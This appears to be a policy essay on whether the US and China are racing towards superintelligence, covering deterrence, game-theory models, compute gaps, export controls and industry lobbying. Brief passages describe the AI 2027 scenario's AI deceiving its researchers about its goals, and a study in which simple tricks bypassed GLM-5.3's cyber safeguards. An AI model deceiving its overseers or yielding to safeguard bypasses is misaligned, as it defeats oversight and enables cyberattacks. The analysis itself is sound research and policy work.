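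Fearon makes the stronger case about what AI could do to a well-protected nuclear arsenal, at least for AI that falls short of a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can predict. His critics are right that mistaken beliefs can also start wars. But if those beliefs are the main problem, convincing both governments that their deterrents are safe might help more than slowing AI down.

In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. She argues that the period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But a race would be hard to keep open, because each side has good reasons to hide its progress.

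In his Perry World House essay, Jon Lindsay dismisses much of this debate as hype that helps AI companies and defence contractors sell their products. But he also lists miscalculation caused by high expectations of AI among the real dangers, so his scepticism doesn't rule out this route to war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that the fear that leads to war in these accounts could also prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

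Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would try to disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and strike data centres only as a last resort. Because each country would expect this, none would make a bid for dominance. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

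MAIM is attractive because it doesn't require countries to trust each other or sign a treaty. They only need to be able to damage each other's projects. MAIM would also give researchers more time to work on safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take MAIM seriously but find several weaknesses. Sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good, because bombing a data centre would not undo progress in algorithms and chips, which would keep making AI more powerful. AI companies may also learn to defend themselves against hackers, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A country might then fire missiles at a data centre because it had misunderstood what was happening inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether MAIM would be more likely than a race to lead to nuclear war, and they leave open whether anyone should pursue it.

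Deterrence also depends on what governments believe. The first premise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China's leaders agreed with Fearon, or thought superintelligence was science fiction, they would have little reason to threaten American data centres. So although MAIM needs less trust than a treaty, it still needs much the same shared view of the stakes.

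### A narrow lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a race month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is the writer who in 2022 had called China "the biggest problem" for a slowdown. The team based the scenario on trends in computing and about 25 role-playing exercises. It reached millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a later interview about the project on the Effective Altruism Forum.

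In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research. China brings its best researchers together in one group, DeepCent, and steals an OpenBrain model. By August 2027, AI makes research on algorithms 25 times as fast at OpenBrain and 10 times as fast at DeepCent, which is two months behind. The White House thinks it must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China", and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats discuss a treaty, but most American officials prefer to extend their lead.

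OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that might expose its real goals. The news leaks. The evidence is "speculative but frightening", and AI 2027 splits into two endings here. In one, OpenBrain continues at full speed and humanity dies out. In the other, it goes back to a less capable model and people survive, but Rodriguez and Cox describe this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

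The short lead makes the warning much harder to heed. If the evidence were conclusive, even a country with no lead would have a reason to stop, because winning would be worthless. With a two-year lead, the company could take even a weak warning seriously. The scenario combines an uncertain warning with a lead of a few months, which is about the worst combination. But China isn't the only pressure, since the company's leaders and the defence officials who make the decision would also lose a great deal of power if they slowed down.

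A scenario can show that such a sequence of events is internally consistent, but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were trying to predict events, not recommend anything. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In July 2026, the same team did make a recommendation, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies in several countries would move forward slowly instead of racing in secret. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

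### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when two selfish states would agree to stop racing. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

In this model, two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose to race or to pause. An AI from a state that races causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while an AI from a state that pauses is always safe. A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for a catastrophe. W measures how much more winning is worth than losing, and C measures how bad a catastrophe is. A catastrophe can be many times worse than the worst kind of defeat, whereas in the 2013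 race model it could be no worse.

As in the 2023 model, luck also affects who wins, and it matters more when uncertainty about the technology (σ) is higher. If two equally capable states both pause, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time at σ = 0.1.

Suppose also that W = 1, so that the winner takes everything. If C is 1.6, a state that pauses alongside its rival gets 0.5 on average. A state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6), which is also about 0.5. Above that value of C, it does better to pause as long as its rival pauses. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

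| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertain technology (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even without an agreement. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma, and both will pause if they have a treaty that each believes the other will keep.

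If one state has a lead, the result partly supports Aschenbrenner. In the conditions of the first row, if the lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 the leader gives up by pausing, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. So a comfortable lead can make the leader more careful, but it can also make its rival more willing to take risks.

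The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than a real one would be. In it, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, with no risk. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and might not make the AI perfectly safe. The model also uses the same C for both states.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. China signed the Bletchley declaration, but its leaders gave up very little by signing. To accept a moratorium, they would have to be afraid enough to give up a chance of winning the race.

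### Racing and slowing compared

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a controlled American win scores 1, a controlled Chinese win 0.3 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that racing gives the United States a 70% chance of leading and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. The expected score from racing is then 0.7 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.553.

Now suppose that the United States slows down and its chance of leading falls to 60%. If the risk of catastrophe falls to 10%, slowing scores 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 0.648, which is clearly better than racing. If the risk falls only to 25%, slowing scores 0.54, which is slightly worse. Slowing beats racing as long as it cuts the risk below about 23%.

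That threshold moves a great deal when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Slowing is better if it cuts the risk below |
|---|---|
| No change | 23% |
| A Chinese win scores 0.9 | 29% |
| A Chinese win scores 0 | 18% |
| Slowing cuts the chance of leading to 40% | 5% |
| Racing carries only a 10% risk | 1% |
| China slows too, and the chance of leading stays at 70% | 30% |

The dispute therefore depends on how much safer a slowdown would make people and how much of the American lead it would give up. Opinions about the Chinese government matter less than one might expect. Even somebody who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should want to slow down if this cuts the risk of extinction from 30% to 15% and lowers the chance of leading by only ten percentage points. If slowing down makes nobody safer, there is little reason to do it, even for somebody who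 doesn't much mind a Chinese victory.

The last row shows why critics of racing care so much about an agreement. If both countries slow down and the US remains just as likely to lead, any reduction in risk is worth having.

### If China cheats or sees less danger

One reply is that nobody could verify such an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, and both are spreading throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would therefore see many military and commercial secrets too.

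Katzke and Futerman use an earlier version of the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. They admit that monitoring becomes harder if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed or developers can spread the work over many sites.

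A more immediate problem is that an inspector might find it very hard to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial one, because companies train their most capable models to sell them. An agreement would probably have to limit all large training projects, including profitable ones, or require close inspection of how companies use their chips. Either way, governments would have to give up much more than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Imperfect checks might still be enough, but only if both sides think mutual restraint is much better than a race.

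Vaynman and Volpe would rather have the leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI easy to recognise. This might calm fears about weapons but would do little if a commercial laboratory lost control of its own model.

A second reply is that China may not share the critics' estimate of the risk. Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments understand the danger, and Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief to future work. The Roussel model can still illustrate what such a difference might do. If two equally capable states face the conditions in the first row of thresholds, and the United States sets C at 10 while China sets it at 1, the United States pauses and China races. The American chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because China now wins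 most of the time and takes no extra care.

This is a good argument against slowing down alone when the race is close and the rival isn't worried. It is also a reason to share any evidence of danger with the rival, because the rival's beliefs about the danger matter as much as its promises.

In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic prefers to build a larger lead first. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic also thinks the lead would help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about safety. With a lead that long, the United States would lose much less by slowing down. But if China's leaders came to believe that superintelligence would be decisive, the lead would also give them the reason to attack that Katzke and Futerman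 describe.

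## Whether China is racing towards superintelligence: the evidence to late 2026

"China is racing" can mean that the government is aiming at superintelligence, that Chinese companies are, or that one of them could get there first. In late 2026, the government mostly wants to spread AI through the economy, while several leading companies say they want AGI or superintelligence. Their models are some months behind the best American ones, but China has far fewer chips.

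### What the government is aiming at

The fullest statement of the government's aims is the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, in which the State Council (2025) called for AI to spread through science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Its targets are mainly about adoption. In the translation by CSET (2025), smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the target for 2030 as more than 90%. China could meet both targets with models a year behind the American ones. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post noted that the initiative stopped short of pursuing AGI, but argued that its emphasis on basic capabilities pointed to ambitions well beyond immediate applications.

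In March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. One sentence encourages work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and then calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The poster thought the planners probably didn't understand what AGI would mean, because they gave it only half a sentence in a 140-page document.

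Even the translation is disputed, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or simply "general-purpose AI", which would describe any modern chatbot. A commenter on *China declares AGI development* pointed out that Chinese AI plans had used the phrase since 2017. Another replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that officials pay more attention to five-year plans because their promotions usually depend on them. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates the phrase as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it.

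Most specialists still think the plan is about using AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an analysis by Concordia AI, found many phrases taken almost word for word from the AI+ document and concluded that the government was still focused on near-term applications. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* also says the priority is broad deployment rather than an exclusive focus on the frontier.

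However, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more use of AI and autonomous systems. So China is competing hard in AI, including military AI, but it could want better drones and more productive factories without trying to build superintelligence.

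A government racing towards superintelligence would probably gather its chips in one place. In the AI 2027 scenario, a single group of researchers ends up with almost half of China's AI compute. China's actual national computing programme has spread its resources widely. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 other large data centres and 60 AI computing centres in 2023. Many of these have little to do with frontier AI, but there is no public sign of a central project that draws on them.

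The government has also encouraged companies to publish their models. The AI+ document promotes open-source AI, and China's leading developers let anybody, including their American rivals, download their best models. This openness makes much more sense for a country that wants its technology used everywhere than for one that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner power over everybody else.

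None of this rules out a secret programme, and the government could stop companies from publishing their models at short notice.

### What the companies say and spend

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off known abroad as Z.ai, also describes AGI as its goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, saying that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

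So at least some people in China want to build superintelligence. But companies everywhere talk about AGI partly to attract investors and staff, so it's worth looking at what they spend.

Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $90 billion on capital investments in 2025 alone. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, on research and development in 2024, according to its accounts. DeepSeek is private and grew out of Liang's hedge fund, so less is known about its budget, but the chips Amodei believed it had in early 2025 were worth around $1 billion.

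These sums are enough to build very good models but too small for an all-out attempt to beat American companies to superintelligence, unless Chinese companies find a much cheaper route. Much of Alibaba's money pays for ordinary cloud services.

Chinese developers have said this themselves. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described technology leaders there as tempering expectations. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years. He explained that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve customers.

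### How many months behind

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This comparison is a rough proxy because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026) gives one estimate for general capability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He took the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and looked up its score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier.

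When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was only 64 days. The other 29 days had passed since then. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then suddenly shrinks, so an estimate depends a lot on when it is made. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI has found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some models had taken only a few of the tests, so small differences in the scores may not mean much.

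Other groups have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI also has an index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are hidden from developers.

| What was compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
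| General capability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The last two rows give reason to doubt the others. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar ones, so that its score overstates its ability. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, or rely on it more, the real gap is closer to the one in the last two rows.

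There is no clear trend in the size of the gap either. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed after being 6–10 months for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to the list of studies in its *Open-weight models*.

All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters to the argument about racing because a country could use its best model for research or espionage long before the model goes on sale. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so it's unclear whether counting them would widen or narrow the estimated gap, although American companies have more compute to build them with.

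### How much compute China has

The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove, which shows how much power the computers inside can use. They worked out which buildings were running from clues such as blurred cooling fans and parked cars, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

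Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, had about 14 times as much. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The report's best estimate is that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

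Cottier and Bye searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger's main chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the site held about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This is further evidence that China has not concentrated its compute in one place.

Two data centres are a small sample, but wider figures look similar. In a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

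China's great strength is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building power plants on an enormous scale could help China narrow the gap. Cheap, plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips such as Huawei's, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### Why the two gaps differ

China is only a few months behind despite having so little compute, partly because it costs less to match an existing model than to develop the first one. If better algorithms cut costs about fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, a developer that waits needs fewer chips to reach the same capability.

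This can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose China has a seventh of America's compute, close to what Bogaart and colleagues' figures imply, and everything else is equal. At Amodei's rate, China would need about 17 months to match an American model. The estimates in the table are all much shorter.

National compute totals are a poor guide to how much goes into any single model. Several American companies divide their country's compute, and they use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese company can narrow the gap with American companies by putting a larger share of its compute into training. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

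The gap in months measures how soon a rival can match today's best model. Compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments it can try. If AI starts to do most AI research, the country with seven times as much compute could run roughly seven times as many AI researchers of the same quality, and a three-month lead might grow quickly.

This is why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Someone who looks only at the three-month gap may think that the United States can't risk even a short delay, while someone who looks at compute may think that it has plenty of room to slow down. Deciding whether American companies should slow down requires knowing how long China would then take to overtake the United States, which neither gap shows.

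### Distillation and the November chip rule

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers from scratch. The USCC, the commission that had proposed the AGI "Manhattan Project", reported in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have all been accused of large-scale distillation. It added that China's leaders had pressed companies to use Chinese hardware but had not put similar pressure on them over how they trained their models.

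Distillation shortens the gap in months but doesn't change the gap in compute. It also makes Chinese companies depend on American ones. If American companies stopped improving their models, a Chinese company could use distillation to catch up but would have to go further on its own. So the three-month gap probably makes China look closer to overtaking the United States than it is. But nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, and Chinese companies have also produced original research.

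Renting foreign chips narrows both gaps. In October, the Russian trade site ServerNews relayed a forecast reported by the South China Morning Post (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). It put Chinese access to foreign cloud services at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals the capacity of about 12 data centres the size of Horinger, and satellite images of China would show none of it.

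The US government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need an American licence if a data centre uses them to supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the government and American AI companies also acted against chip smuggling and distillation that month.

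These measures should widen both gaps. If the government enforces the rule, Chinese companies will immediately lose the compute they rent. The gap in months should grow later, because models that come out this winter will mostly have been trained on chips that companies could still rent. Raschka's estimate, made two weeks after the rule took effect, is therefore almost no evidence of whether the rule works. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to nine months. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major models, twice as long as before, if it loses its rented chips completely.

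Like the earlier controls, the measures give China a reason to build its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to monitor. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which Liang spoke in detail about Huawei's systems and the future of Chinese hardware. It also examines a claim by Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If companies can do this routinely, American controls will be somewhat less effective.

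### Chinese work on catastrophic risk

If China is close behind, it matters how careful its developers are. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about the dangers of advanced AI in the late 2010s. The 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit gave the subject more standing in China. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, some of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

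The group's well-connected leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues think a recent speech by President Xi Jinping suggests that the group may be influencing China's leaders.

But the association has much less power than its description suggests. The British and American institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, while the Chinese association is a network of existing universities and research centres that mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would take on testing or regulation at home. Some of its members do test models, for example by checking whether a model will help somebody make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of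 these tests is sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports the association mainly because it wants a place in international talks.

The association is good evidence that influential people in China take catastrophic risk seriously, but weak evidence that this concern would stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

GLM-5.3 gives more reason for doubt. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The same tricks did not work on Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers designed the tests and work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and gains if customers think Chinese models are unsafe. But a US government testing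 centre had also found GLM-5.3 powerful, rating it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity.

Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes in Firefox to build attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses before attackers do.

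Stronger safeguards would offer limited protection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them. This is also true of American open-weight models. The tests concern misuse by people, so they don't show whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of an AI. But the results are a reason to care about safety in the country that comes second, because a company that is several months behind can still cause a disaster by publishing a powerful model with weak safeguards.

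### The "dangerous fiction" and the dispute over who misjudged China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders had joined such a race, and that Americans had done most to spread the story. The story was dangerous because, as he and Cave had warned in 2018, talk of a race could start a real one.

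The Chinese policy documents of 2025 and 2026 mostly support his view of the government. "Fiction" is harder to defend as a description of the companies, given what Alibaba's chief executive has said. Who started the story doesn't matter very much. American companies benefit from the idea of a race, which is a reason to check their evidence, but the idea could still be right.

In 2025, a member of the forum LessWrong accused the AI safety community of the opposite mistake, underestimating China. The member had collected old statements by well-known figures. One had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk, and another that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete for AGI. DeepSeek had since produced a model close to the American frontier. The member complained that the errors were all in the same direction, that people had relied on them when calling for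 a pause, and that hardly anyone had admitted to being wrong.

One of those people replied that the statement had been reasonable at the time, and compared the complaint to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, when one came in 2008. Another, the journalist who had found no evidence in the 2024 commission report that China was racing, said he had never claimed to know that China was not racing. He conceded that a forecast he had shared, about a lack of Chinese interest and investment in an AI race, had not held up as well as other parts of the same comment.

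Others thought the main predictions had been that China lacked compute and that its government valued stability and control, and they considered both still true. They also pointed out that a company can want excellent language models without believing in AGI.

Much of the dispute was about what "racing" means. The journalist suggested looking for something dramatic, such as a government gathering large amounts of compute into a project that it owned or paid for. He thought the United States wasn't racing by that standard either, though some American companies were. The critic found this too narrow, arguing that China's companies had caught up, whatever the government's plan was, and that a pause that didn't include them would fail.

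Both were partly right, but about different questions. The critic was right that many people had underestimated Chinese companies, and later evidence has strengthened that case. A pause that assumed China was years behind would have been a mistake. But a good model is not evidence that its developer's government wants superintelligence, and the prediction about compute has held up well. The critic's strongest argument did not depend on Chinese intentions. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, every additional capable developer adds to the danger, even one that only wants to sell chatbots.

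### How quickly China could change course

The evidence about the government's aims could quickly become outdated. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. China's leaders could decide at any time, without announcing it, that superintelligence is possible and decisive.

American talk might push China's leaders towards that decision, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, but there is little sign so far that it has. The US commission called for a "Manhattan Project" in November 2024, and 16 months later the Chinese plan contained half a sentence on general AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but China's leaders may have doubted that the United States would act on the proposal. A real American project, or a demonstration of what advanced AI could do, would be much harder for them to ignore. If they then changed their minds, it would be hard to tell why, because the chip controls and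 the success of China's own companies have also given them reasons to take AI more seriously.

Capability changes more slowly than intentions. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, and Cottier and Bye rate each at about 0.76 of an H100. If the government had seized all of them for a single project, it would have had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s, roughly 60% of Colossus 2's computing power. China also has Nvidia chips and older Huawei ones, so the total would be higher. But many of the chips would be in the wrong place, and taking them would disrupt the companies and services that the AI+ initiative is meant to help.

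New sites also take time to build. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of construction to full operation, and their construction is visible in satellite images. The United States would therefore probably have some warning of a Chinese attempt to win by building more. It would have much less warning if China stole an American model, or if better algorithms let China build superintelligence with the chips it already has.

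## 2024 to mid-2026: the race as an argument against safety rules

If competition with China makes AI more dangerous, it should have changed some decisions about safety, for example by leading a government to drop a rule or a company to cut a test. American companies and politicians did cite China when arguing against safety rules in these years, but they usually had other reasons too, so it is harder to show that the argument changed the outcome.

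### What companies used the argument for

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China. Lu described the findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits. That account covers the period from China's 2017 AI plan to the spring of 2026 and draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying documents and interviews with China specialists.

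The four found that companies used the argument to ask for different things. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". The chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. Anthropic wanted China to have fewer American chips, while Nvidia wanted to sell it more, and both said their policy would help America win.

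Examples like these show that companies found the argument useful, but they don't show how often it worked. Companies also did not create the story alone. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the narrative was driven mainly by officials and commentators treating AI as a matter of national security.

In one of the earliest cases, the race was used to seek public money rather than to oppose a safety rule. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* recounts that when the officials asked for a source, he answered "I've heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US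 Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

This is one magazine's account of conversations nine years earlier, and it doesn't establish what Altman believed. It suggests that the race narrative was useful to a company well before ChatGPT. But Altman was asking for money, so it isn't evidence that the rivalry weakened a safeguard.

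### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to adopting a binding rule when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophes from the most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to give safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm.

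The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, but mentioned China only once in its letter to Wiener, where it said that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage. It mostly argued that national security was a federal matter and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

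Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September without mentioning China. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in national security.

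The China argument may have influenced Newsom in private, since a veto message contains the reasons a governor wants to make public. But Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress had urged a veto, and Newsom's caution could be explained by a fear of losing companies to other states, which California would have had even if China had no AI industry.

A year later, OpenAI emphasized competition with China more. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors. He also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations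 had held back California's aerospace industry.

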